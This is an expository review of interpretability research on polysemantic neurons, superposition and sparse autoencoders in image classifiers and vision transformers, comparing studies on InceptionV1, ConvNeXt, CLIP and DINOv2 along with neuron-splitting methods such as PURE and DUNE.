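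Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features. A dog produces the activation vector (1, 0.5) and a cat produces (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both animals, so both are polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons. A later layer can recover the two strengths exactly:

- dog = (4x₁ − 2x₂)/3
- cat = (4x₂ − 2x₁)/3

This works even when both animals are present, unlike in superposition, where some combinations are impossible to tell apart. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two features at right angles. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, but no information is lost.

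Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. For example, a transformer's residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, even though its entries are not neurons in the usual sense.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses rotated axes to explain polysemantic neurons in a ResNet-50, including one that responds to lipstick and wild boars. This explanation is less convincing for a ResNet-50 than for a residual stream, because the ResNet-50 neurons have passed through ReLU, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that features may still not do so.

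Chance is another possible cause. Before training, a network's weights are random, so for any given feature, some neuron will happen to respond slightly more than the others. Training tends to amplify that difference. If the same neuron starts out responding most to two features, it may end up representing both. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

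"What Causes Polysemanticity?" studied a network like the one Elhage and colleagues used, but with enough neurons for every feature and a penalty that pushed each feature onto a single neuron. Two features could share a neuron if one increased its value and the other decreased it. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron and a 1 in 2 chance of having opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m), which is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons, and 4 for the same features and 4,096 neurons. Experiments matched the formula fairly well.

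This version of the mechanism doesn't explain the neuron that responds positively to both cats and cars. Each training input also contained just one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. Real features sometimes appear together, and sharing a neuron can then cause errors, so training would favor separating them.

Neurons may also become polysemantic because there are more ways to mix features than to keep them apart. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports polysemantic neurons in trained toy networks with fewer features than neurons. It points out that far more of the possible solutions use overlapping sets of neurons than separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping solution. Randomness during training could also contribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions dropout, which switches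 off neurons at random and so encourages a network to represent the same thing in several places.

### Mixed selectivity in brains

Some neuroscientists think mixed neurons are useful in themselves. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of task variables, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Fusi and colleagues (2016) reviewed this line of work.

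The benefit is that later neurons can compute more from the same layer. Suppose a later neuron should respond when a picture contains a cat or a car, but not both. No weighted sum of a cat neuron and a car neuron, compared with a threshold, can do this. With a third neuron that responds only when both are present, it is easy:

cat + car − 2 × both

Neurons that combine variables nonlinearly make the activity of the whole population vary along more dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe how Rigotti and colleagues' recordings reached the maximum possible number of dimensions, but only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. A simulated population of unmixed neurons with the same noise did not reach the maximum. However, Orhan and Ma (2015) found that one form of mixing makes the original variables harder to recover.

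This may not explain polysemantic neurons in image classifiers, because the "both" neuron above responds to a combination, while the cat and car neuron responds to a cat or a car alone.

### The polytope view

Black and colleagues question whether directions are the right unit. Each ReLU neuron switches between off and on at a flat boundary. The boundaries from many neurons divide the space of activation vectors into a huge number of regions called polytopes. Inside each region, the rest of the network is a linear function, but that function changes from region to region, so the same direction could have different meanings in different regions. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring regions that the network treats similarly.

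"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested the idea on InceptionV1 and on a language model, GPT-2. Most groups of similar activation vectors contained only one kind of thing, such as a particular type of animal. In InceptionV1, polytope boundaries were packed more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it became more consistent in later layers.

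The evidence for another prediction was weaker. Multiplying an activation vector by a large number can change the classification, for example from cougar to cheetah. If meanings change at boundaries, these changes should happen where boundaries are dense, but many happened where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues also used the standard method of non-negative matrix factorisation to find directions in both networks that were largely monosemantic across all regions. So directions seem to work reasonably well in practice, even if their meaning may not hold everywhere. The polytope view is also compatible with superposition, because the boundaries between polytopes may stop overlapping features from interfering.

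### Tests on image networks

If shared neurons limit a network, giving it more neurons should help, even without more weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They split each neuron into two or four, divided its input weights among the new neurons, and removed the smallest weights to keep the number of weights the same. They then trained the split and unsplit networks for equally long.

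The first experiment used a logical task in which the features were known. A network with eight neurons had to learn eight rules, each involving four inputs, and reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. Splitting the neurons so that the inputs for each rule stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent, while splitting them at random raised it to 88.7 per cent.

Splitting also improved image classifiers, including a small convolutional network trained on photographs from 100 classes. The gains were largest when there were few neurons, and for a given number of neurons they grew with the number of classes, as expected if features were competing for neurons. But random splits worked about as well as splits based on estimated features, so the estimates were probably poor. Kong and colleagues measured interference in the image classifiers by how similar the neurons' weights were, and this measure does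 not show that the neurons became monosemantic.

Other tests use adversarial examples, images changed very slightly to fool a classifier. If features overlap, an attacker can activate many of them a little, so that their interference adds up to a strong false signal. Shi and colleagues review three such studies:

- Stevinson and colleagues (2026) narrowed one layer in vision transformers and found that attacks followed the overlaps between classes more closely. They measured overlaps between the directions for the final classes, not between internal features.
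- Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of a ResNet-18 more accurately when the network was harder to fool, which could mean that it had less superposition.
- Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from the activity of an autoencoder's latents, and found that it can rise as a network becomes harder to fool.

The last two results are hard to reconcile, and both depend on autoencoders to measure the thing in question. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. Superposition seems the most likely main cause in image classifiers because it fits the car circuit, the results from splitting neurons and the greater polysemanticity of the narrow ResNet-18, but none of these rules out a large contribution from chance.

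### What a sparse autoencoder should find

| Explanation | Latents needed | What the latents should be like |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More than the layer has neurons | One feature each, with errors when overlapping features appear together |
| Chance or rotated axes | No more than the layer has neurons | One feature each, with any extra latents splitting or repeating features |
| Mixed selectivity | Depends on how many combinations matter | Often combinations of things, with many latents active at once |
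| Polytope view | Possibly several per direction | Meanings that change with a latent's strength or with the other active latents |

If chance or rotated axes fully explained why neurons respond to unrelated things, a sparse autoencoder could still work, but it wouldn't need a large dictionary. Older methods such as independent component analysis, which finds at most as many directions as there are neurons, might do equally well. Mixed selectivity suits sparse autoencoders less well, because they assume that most features are absent from any given input, whereas in the mixed selectivity experiments every task variable has a value on every trial. If the capacity explanation is right, some features will also be missing from any dictionary, because the network never represented them.

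Comparing small and large dictionaries is therefore an obvious test of superposition, but finding many interpretable latents in a large dictionary would not prove it, because feature splitting could produce the same result.

Polysemantic latents would not disprove it either. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that an autoencoder's latents can become polysemantic when two features often appear together, even if the features are statistically independent. So an autoencoder could mix features that the network represents separately.

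## Do sparse autoencoders split polysemantic neurons in convolutional networks?

Sparse autoencoders have split some polysemantic neurons in convolutional networks into latents that are easier to interpret. Most of the evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Other methods split these neurons by examining their inputs, and one does so without changing the network's output.

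### Early layers of InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Other researchers had already catalogued the neurons in these layers, so Gorton could compare the autoencoders' latents with known neurons.

Most positions in an image, such as those showing only background, produce small activation vectors. Gorton took vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring those with large activations. Training ran through about 5 billion vectors, or roughly 500 passes over the sample. The expansion factor was 2 in the first layer, 4 in the next two and 8 in the last two.

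Favouring large activations saved computing power, but it meant the autoencoders were trained less on weak activations, where La Rosa and colleagues found the least specific responses. Gorton guarded against a related problem by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and a latent's maximum activation, rather than looking only at the images that activated it most.

In the second layer, one of the resulting latents responds fairly cleanly to a brightness gradient. Attempts to classify neuron 44, which contributes most to this latent, had failed. The autoencoder divides this neuron's activity among latents for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and more complex stripe-like patterns. In a later layer, mixed3b, a neuron that responds to boundaries with fur on one side contributes to two latents, one for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

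The second example is more a refinement than a separation of unrelated things. Gorton also used a single dictionary size for each layer, so the results don't show whether the autoencoders needed more latents than neurons, as superposition predicts.

### Curve detectors that no neuron provides

InceptionV1's curve detectors are neurons in mixed3b that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. Together they cover many orientations but leave gaps. Gorton tested the sparse autoencoder latents on synthetic images of curves with varying orientation and radius, and found that some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between neurons.

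This is the best evidence in the study, because a synthetic curve, unlike a photograph, contains little else that could activate the latent, and the existing neurons offer a clear comparison. The layer evidently carried information about the missing orientations in combinations of neurons. However, orientation varies continuously, so an autoencoder could in principle learn a latent for any angle, and we can't infer how many separate features the network has from the number of new detectors.

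### The double curve neuron

Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton looked for the latents whose dictionary directions gave this neuron the most weight, and found three. One responded to curves in the first orientation, one to curves in the second, and the third still responded to both.

The third latent could be a real feature or a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties and found the corresponding latents in each. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve latent fell, while those of the two single curve latents rose.

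The growth of the single curve latents is more informative than the weakening of the double curve latent. A stronger penalty tends to shrink every latent, so the double curve latent might have weakened even if it represented something real. But the single curve latents grew despite the penalty, which suggests that they took over activity the double curve latent had accounted for. This supports Gorton's suspicion that the double curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the double curve latent shrank but did not disappear, and a stronger penalty can also push a rare but real feature into other latents.

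Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. The study examines what activates the latents but doesn't test how InceptionV1 uses them.

### Features spread across branches

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In mixed3a, Gorton trained on only the 3×3 branch, and in mixed3b on only the 5×5 branch, assuming that a feature would mostly stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best.

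Gorton later added an appendix showing that this assumption was often wrong. She trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each latent's positive weight came from neurons in the 5×5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, and many latents seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main example is less affected than most. But an autoencoder trained on one branch can't separate features that overlap across several.

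Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained on whole layers. This study covered the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with TopK autoencoders that had an expansion factor of 16 and 32 active latents per vector. Bozoukov found that latents concentrated in the 5×5 branch often had a common theme:

- In mixed4a, they responded to complex geometric shapes.
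- In mixed4b, they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left.
- In mixed4c, there was a mixture of poses and more general animal features.
- In mixed4d and mixed4e, they tended to respond to particular species.

A 1×1 branch in mixed4d seemed to specialise in colour. Bozoukov also traced a path from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to a general animal latent in mixed4c, and then to latents for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. He found these links by removing the activation vector most related to a latent, looking for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and picking the latent most similar to that vector. Removing a whole vector also removes everything else it represents, so this method doesn't show that one latent causes the next.

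The evidence for specialisation is uneven too. About 40 per cent of the length of the mixed4c latent's direction lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If "length" has its usual geometric meaning, that is only slightly more than the 35 per cent, or √(64/512), for a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons. Some other latents are clearly more concentrated. Bozoukov presents examples of a trend rather than a full catalogue, and doesn't measure how many polysemantic neurons the autoencoders separated.

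### Aircraft parts in a ConvNeXt

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design. Sharma first trained the network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2 per cent accuracy, and then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the network's last grid of activation vectors (7 by 7 positions, with 768 numbers at each).

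The autoencoder's reconstructions explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the activations. But Sharma doesn't report how many latents were active at once, and good reconstruction is easier when many are.

Sharma selected eight latents that looked interpretable and covered a variety of aircraft parts. Even these were not cleanly monosemantic. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to areas around the engine, and the 50 patches that activated it most all came from Boeing 737s. It may therefore detect a type of aircraft as much as a part. Sharma did not inspect the network's own neurons this way, so the study can't show that the latents are less polysemantic than the neurons.

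Two further experiments tested whether the latents affected the classifier's output. In the first, Sharma blurred the patch where a latent was most active, together with its neighbours. This changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent when he blurred a random region of the same size. In the second, he set the latent to zero at all 49 positions, and the prediction never changed. The score for the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, whereas blurring had reduced it by 4.5.

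So the latents point to important parts of the image, but no single latent is essential to the prediction. Both comparisons with random choices are weak. A random region may show sky instead of the aircraft, and a random latent is likely to be inactive, in which case setting it to zero does nothing. Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over several latents, and that removing groups of related latents would be a better test.

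### Splitting a neuron without an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for a whole layer. To separate the meanings of just one neuron, it may be simpler to sort the images that activate that neuron.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split polysemantic neurons in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped those with similar activation vectors. They then removed outliers from each group and averaged the remaining vectors to get a "concept vector", a direction that can involve every neuron in the layer. For neuron 35, this method gave one direction for apples and another for sports.

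The number of directions depends on the threshold for how different two groups must be to count as separate. A neuron for underwater scenes yielded separate directions for divers and for general underwater scenes at one threshold, but a single direction at a higher threshold.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the concept vectors from the first eight neurons on eight people. Given sets of images, the participants always identified the one that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97 per cent of the time. These results show that the groups are coherent, which the method almost guarantees because it builds each direction by averaging similar images. They don't show that the network uses the direction as a unit.

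Activation vectors also reflect everything in an image, including things that have nothing to do with the neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore grouped images by what had activated the neuron. For each image, they calculated the contribution of every neuron i in the layer below to the neuron k under study:

contribution of i = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, and the second factor is how strongly neuron k responds to a small change in aᵢ. Suppose a neuron responds to cats through lower neurons for fur, and to cars through lower neurons for wheels. The contributions then form two groups, which PURE treats as two "virtual" neurons. PURE assigns a new image to the group whose contributions are most similar to the image's own.

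In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, PURE separated printed letters from orcas, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with O'Mahony and colleagues' approach of grouping by activation vectors, and used CLIP to measure how similar the grouped images were. PURE separated the groups better in three sizes of ResNet, whether they divided each neuron into two, three, four or five parts.

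CLIP is an imperfect measure here. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dog ears, which CLIP treats as different. PURE's assumption can also fail, because one concept may reach a neuron by several routes. InceptionV1's dog-head neurons, for example, combine separate pathways for heads facing left and right. PURE could split such a neuron in two even though it is multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

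PURE sorts images but doesn't add any new units to the network, which makes it hard to apply tools such as feature visualisation to the separate meanings. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the neuron with actual units. One neuron in a ResNet-50 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They copied it twice, removing the connections specific to cauliflowers from one copy and those specific to clocks from the other. Both copies still had the connections that belonged to neither concept, so a third unit subtracted these once:

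original neuron = clock unit + cauliflower unit − shared unit

The network's output therefore stayed the same. Across the neurons that Hesse and colleagues split in this layer, the matching unit's activation averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original neuron's, while the other unit's was slightly negative. But the method needs class labels to find the two concepts, and they split neurons into only two units.

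### DUNE against sparse autoencoders

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels and allows any number of parts. It collects the positions where a neuron is most active and multiplies each input by its weight to find that input's contribution. A clustering algorithm then groups positions with similar contributions and determines the number of groups. Each group becomes a subunit. If an input matters clearly more to some subunits than to the rest, those subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, DUNE divides the weight equally among all the subunits.

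Take an invented neuron that responds to both cats and cars:

| Input | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contrast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a car picture with wheels and contrast both at 1 and no fur, the cat subunit gives 0.5 and the car subunit gives 3.5. These add up to 4, exactly what the original neuron computes before its nonlinear function. The sums match for any picture because the weights in each row add up to the original weight. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee an exact match, because its reconstruction always leaves some error.

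Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE directly with sparse autoencoders, using three measures of interpretability:

- Three vision-language models looked at the nine images that most activated each of two units, and voted on which set was more coherent.
- The C-Score measures how similar a unit's 100 most activating images are, according to the network's own activation vectors.
- SIM@1 measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, including weak activations.

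The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. DUNE beat every autoencoder in the vote and on the C-Score, where it scored 64.9 against 56.9 for the best of them. Its lead on SIM@1, 34.1 against 33.0, was within the variation between runs. With DUNE, classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent, while the autoencoders that scored best for interpretability lost between 1.4 and 3 points. Splitting neurons at random gave much lower scores than DUNE, so the improvement did not come simply from having more units.

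The results differed for ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. The four autoencoders had an expansion factor of 8, and DUNE's was 7.6.

| Method | Place in the vote | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.70% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.69% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 86.67% |
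| DUNE | 4 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.74% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.66% |
| Original neurons | 6 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.74% |

The Matching Pursuit version selects latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. The Archetypal version keeps its dictionary directions close to real activation vectors.

Three of the four autoencoders beat DUNE in the vote, and all four beat it on SIM@1, where DUNE hardly improved on the original neurons. DUNE narrowly had the highest C-Score. Its exactness gave it little advantage here, because the autoencoders lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

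The comparison was reasonably fair. The dictionaries were similar in size, and Bağcı and colleagues tried at least nine settings for each type of autoencoder. They chose the settings for accurate reconstruction and sparsity rather than interpretability, which might have slightly disadvantaged the autoencoders. DUNE could also use the layer's inputs, while the autoencoders had only its outputs. So DUNE did not beat sparse autoencoders at making a convolutional network interpretable, although one layer of one network is a small sample. The studies of concept vectors, PURE, and the clock and cauliflower neuron included no comparison with a sparse autoencoder, and Bağcı and colleagues didn't score those methods.

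DUNE did better than sparse autoencoders at removing objects from image captions. In LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures, setting the relevant subunits to zero removed the target object from 69 per cent of captions and kept 56 per cent of the other objects. The best autoencoder result, judged by the product of these two figures, was 53 per cent removed and 60 per cent kept.

DUNE is less suited to finding features that no neuron represents strongly, such as the missing curve detectors. It splits each neuron separately, so a curve at one of the missing orientations would probably appear as weak subunits of several neurons, if at all. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different neurons can encode the same concept. Removing the duplicates would make the layer easier to read, but the network's output would no longer be identical.

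## How does the method carry over to vision transformers?

Sparse autoencoders need almost no redesign for vision transformers. The images that activate a given latent are usually more alike than the images that activate a single entry of the activation vector. Choosing which activation vectors to train on is harder. Depending on which token the vectors come from, a latent can represent a whole image or one small square of it, and some tokens that should represent a square carry information about the whole image instead.

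### Class token or patch tokens

In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, each layer produces 196 patch tokens for a 224 by 224 pixel image, usually along with one class token. An autoencoder trained on the class token gives one set of active latents per image, which is convenient for sorting images but doesn't show where in the image a feature appears. The class token may also leave out some of the image's content. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the class token represented the main object well, but secondary objects less well than the patch tokens covering them.

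Patch tokens show where in an image a feature appears and provide far more training data than class tokens. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) trained autoencoders on both kinds of token from DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. The patch autoencoder had 16,384 latents and trained on 100 million ImageNet tokens, while the class-token autoencoder had 4,096 latents and trained on 2 million. SigLIP 2, which learns from captioned images, has no conventional class token, so patch tokens were the only option for that model.

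However, a patch token doesn't always describe its own patch. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that some patch tokens lose their local content because the model reuses them to store information about the whole image. These tokens tend to have unusually long vectors and to come from plain areas of the background. A latent that is active on a patch of empty sky may therefore have nothing to do with sky.

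*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) deals with this by separating the tokens before training. It trains one autoencoder on the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the longest vectors in layer 8 of a small DINOv2 model (about six in an image of 256 patches), another on the ordinary patches, and a third on registers, which are extra tokens that some models have for storing this kind of information. Järve and colleagues avoid the problem by using only class tokens.

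### The monosemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for how similar a unit's activating images are to one another. The score uses a large set of images and gives more weight to those with stronger activations, whereas Klindt and colleagues had compared only the five most activating images.

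The calculation first rescales a unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, converts every image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity of the two images. The monosemanticity score (MS) is a weighted average of these similarities:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the unit's rescaled activations on images n and m, sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair gets a large weight only if both images activate the unit strongly.

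Suppose two units, A and B, activate on only three images in a large collection: two photographs of parrots and one of a ruler. Unit A's activations on the first parrot, the second parrot and the ruler are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and unit B's are 1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Pair of images | Similarity | Weight for unit A | Weight for unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parrots | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
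| Second parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Unit A scores (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.009) / 1.09, or about 0.68. Unit B scores about 0.21, because most of its weight falls on a parrot and a ruler.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked which grid's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs of grids, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. People agreed with the score on 82.8 per cent of pairs. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. So the score matches human judgement well only when the difference is large. The study doesn't show that the network treats the images as one thing, and later critics have questioned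 whether a high score means that a latent matches a recognisable concept.

### Latents compared with entries of the vector

Pach and colleagues mainly studied a large version of CLIP and trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on its class token. In every layer they tested, the best original "neuron" scored 0.01. With no more latents than neurons, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00.

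The best score overstates how good the typical latent is, since a very wide autoencoder may have a latent that activates on only a few nearly identical images. In an earlier version of the paper, the average Matryoshka latent for the encoder's final output scored 0.16 at an expansion factor of 1, 0.23 at 4 and 0.13 at 64. The typical latent scores higher than a typical neuron but far lower than the best latents.

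The comparison may also make the neurons look worse than they are. Their average score was 0.0135 in every layer, with almost no variation, probably because each entry has a middling value on a typical image. Nearly every pair of images then contributes to the score, which approaches the similarity of two random photographs. An entry whose top images all showed parrots could get the same low score. Most of these "neurons" were also entries of the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues would not call neurons. The user study is better evidence that high-scoring latents are more coherent, because participants saw only the most activating images.

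Scores were higher in later layers. With an expansion factor of 4, BatchTopK latents averaged 0.04 in layer 11, 0.08 in layer 17 and 0.20 in layers 22 and 23. The late layers may represent cleaner features, but DINOv2 compares whole images, so an earlier latent for a colour or texture could score poorly even if it responded to only one thing.

### Width and sparsity

About 90 per cent of the latents scored higher than the original neurons even when the autoencoder had no more latents than the vector had entries. If superposition causes polysemanticity, an autoencoder should need extra latents to recover all the features, but much of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on them. That would fit the rotated-axes explanation, though a small dictionary could also recover the most important features from superposition.

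As latents were added, the average score rose up to an expansion factor of 4, then fell. The number of latents above any given score kept rising, so a wider dictionary contains more good latents but also many more poor ones.

Allowing fewer active latents had a larger effect, at a cost in reconstruction:

| Active latents per vector | Variance explained | Average MS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
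| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

Pach and colleagues settled on 20 active latents per class token. For patch tokens, *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 per patch from a dictionary of 8,192. In its ImageNet tests, 12 left 14.8 per cent of the variance unexplained. Raising the number to 256 left only 1.2 per cent, but 2,453 latents never activated. Lowering it to 6 also produced many dead latents (1,266). The settings for the two kinds of token are not directly comparable, because 12 latents on each of 196 patches allow up to 2,352 activations per image, compared with 20 for a class token.

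Sparse autoencoders may need more active latents for vision models than for language models. Joseph and colleagues, who released more than 80 trained autoencoders with their Prisma toolkit in 2025, found that effective autoencoders for vision can be much less sparse than those for language. One possible reason is that even a single image patch has a colour, a texture and a position, and is also part of an object.

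### A loose match to biological taxonomy

Pach and colleagues tested whether the groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder run from general to specific, using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labelled by species. They gave the nested groups 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

For each latent, they took the 16 most activating images and found the deepest level of the taxonomy that each pair of species shared. A depth of 3 means the two species share a class, such as birds or mammals, and a depth of 4 means they share an order. From the smallest of the five groups to the largest, the average depths were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

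Later groups of latents were more specific overall, but there is no sign that they follow the taxonomic levels biologists use. The three latents in the first group should have covered whole kingdoms, but they were more specific than those in the second group. The full range of specificity across the groups spans little more than one taxonomic level.

### Steering a language model through its image encoder

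The model LLaVA answers questions about images. Its CLIP encoder converts each image into patch tokens, which a small network passes to a language model. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder after CLIP and set one latent to a chosen value at every patch, leaving the language model unchanged.

In one example, LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. Raising the value of a latent for pencils gave the poem attributes of pencils and eventually made it entirely about them. In another example, LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board. Lowering the value of a latent for knives led it first to describe the knives as wooden utensils and then to leave them out, while still mentioning the strawberries.

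They then steered 100 latents and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers. For comparison, they used difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation vector of one set of inputs from that of another.

| Result | Autoencoder | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
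| Unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The autoencoder disturbed the rest of the answer less, but it was no better at producing the intended change. More than half of the attempts to insert a concept either failed to produce that change or disturbed the rest of the answer. Steering can also be less specific than a latent's top images suggest. For instance, a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not make such fine distinctions, in which case the latent would not be the cause.

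### What adaptation changes in CLIP

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses latents to study how CLIP adapts to a new task. Its autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and was trained on all the tokens from the second-to-last layer of a smaller CLIP model. Because PatchSAE works on patches, it can show that a latent for hens is active on the hen and not on the grass. Another latent responds to the written word "MILK". Many of the rarely active latents had no clear interpretation.

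Lim and colleagues first tested whether the latents carry information that CLIP needs to classify images. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25 per cent with the original activations and 64.82 per cent with the reconstructions. For each class, they then removed the latents that were active most often, which sharply lowered accuracy. Removing the same number of random latents had little effect until the number was large. This is good evidence that the latents hold information about classes, although removing random latents is a weak comparison because most are inactive on any given image.

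They then compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method that adapts it by adding a few trainable tokens to the image and text encoders. CLIP's own weights stay the same, so PatchSAE can be applied to both versions. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, adaptation raised accuracy from 56.3 to 88.1 per cent for the classes in the training data. Yet the most active latents for each class hardly changed. An average of 10.81 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active only afterwards.

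Nine of the 11 datasets showed a similar pattern. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects CLIP's existing features to the right class names. The two exceptions were the texture dataset, with 1.68 newly active latents per class, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with 4.1. EuroSAT's images are the least like ordinary photographs, so CLIP's existing features were plausibly less useful there.

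Accuracy on classes that MaPLe had not trained on fell in four of the 11 datasets, which also fits the idea of new connections tailored to particular classes. But PatchSAE learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it might have had no latent for an entirely new feature created by adaptation. Training that changes CLIP's weights could have a different effect.

In 2025, Olson and colleagues tested the usefulness of latents more broadly in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They found that latents from vision encoders can help detect images unlike the training data, a task that does not require naming the features.

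### Penalties on top of TopK

Because TopK autoencoders ignore all but the k strongest latents, training has no direct reason to make the others small. A latent may therefore hover just below the cutoff on many unrelated images and sometimes rise above it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* tests two penalties that act on the latents' values before the selection. One adds up the values of the latents that TopK is about to discard. The other is the ratio

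‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equally active latents give a ratio of 2, and a single active latent gives 1, whatever its strength. This penalty concentrates the activity in fewer latents without causing shrinkage.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the current batch. Without this restriction, they would push unused latents towards zero, and nothing would counteract them. In one test on CLIP, removing the restriction increased dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

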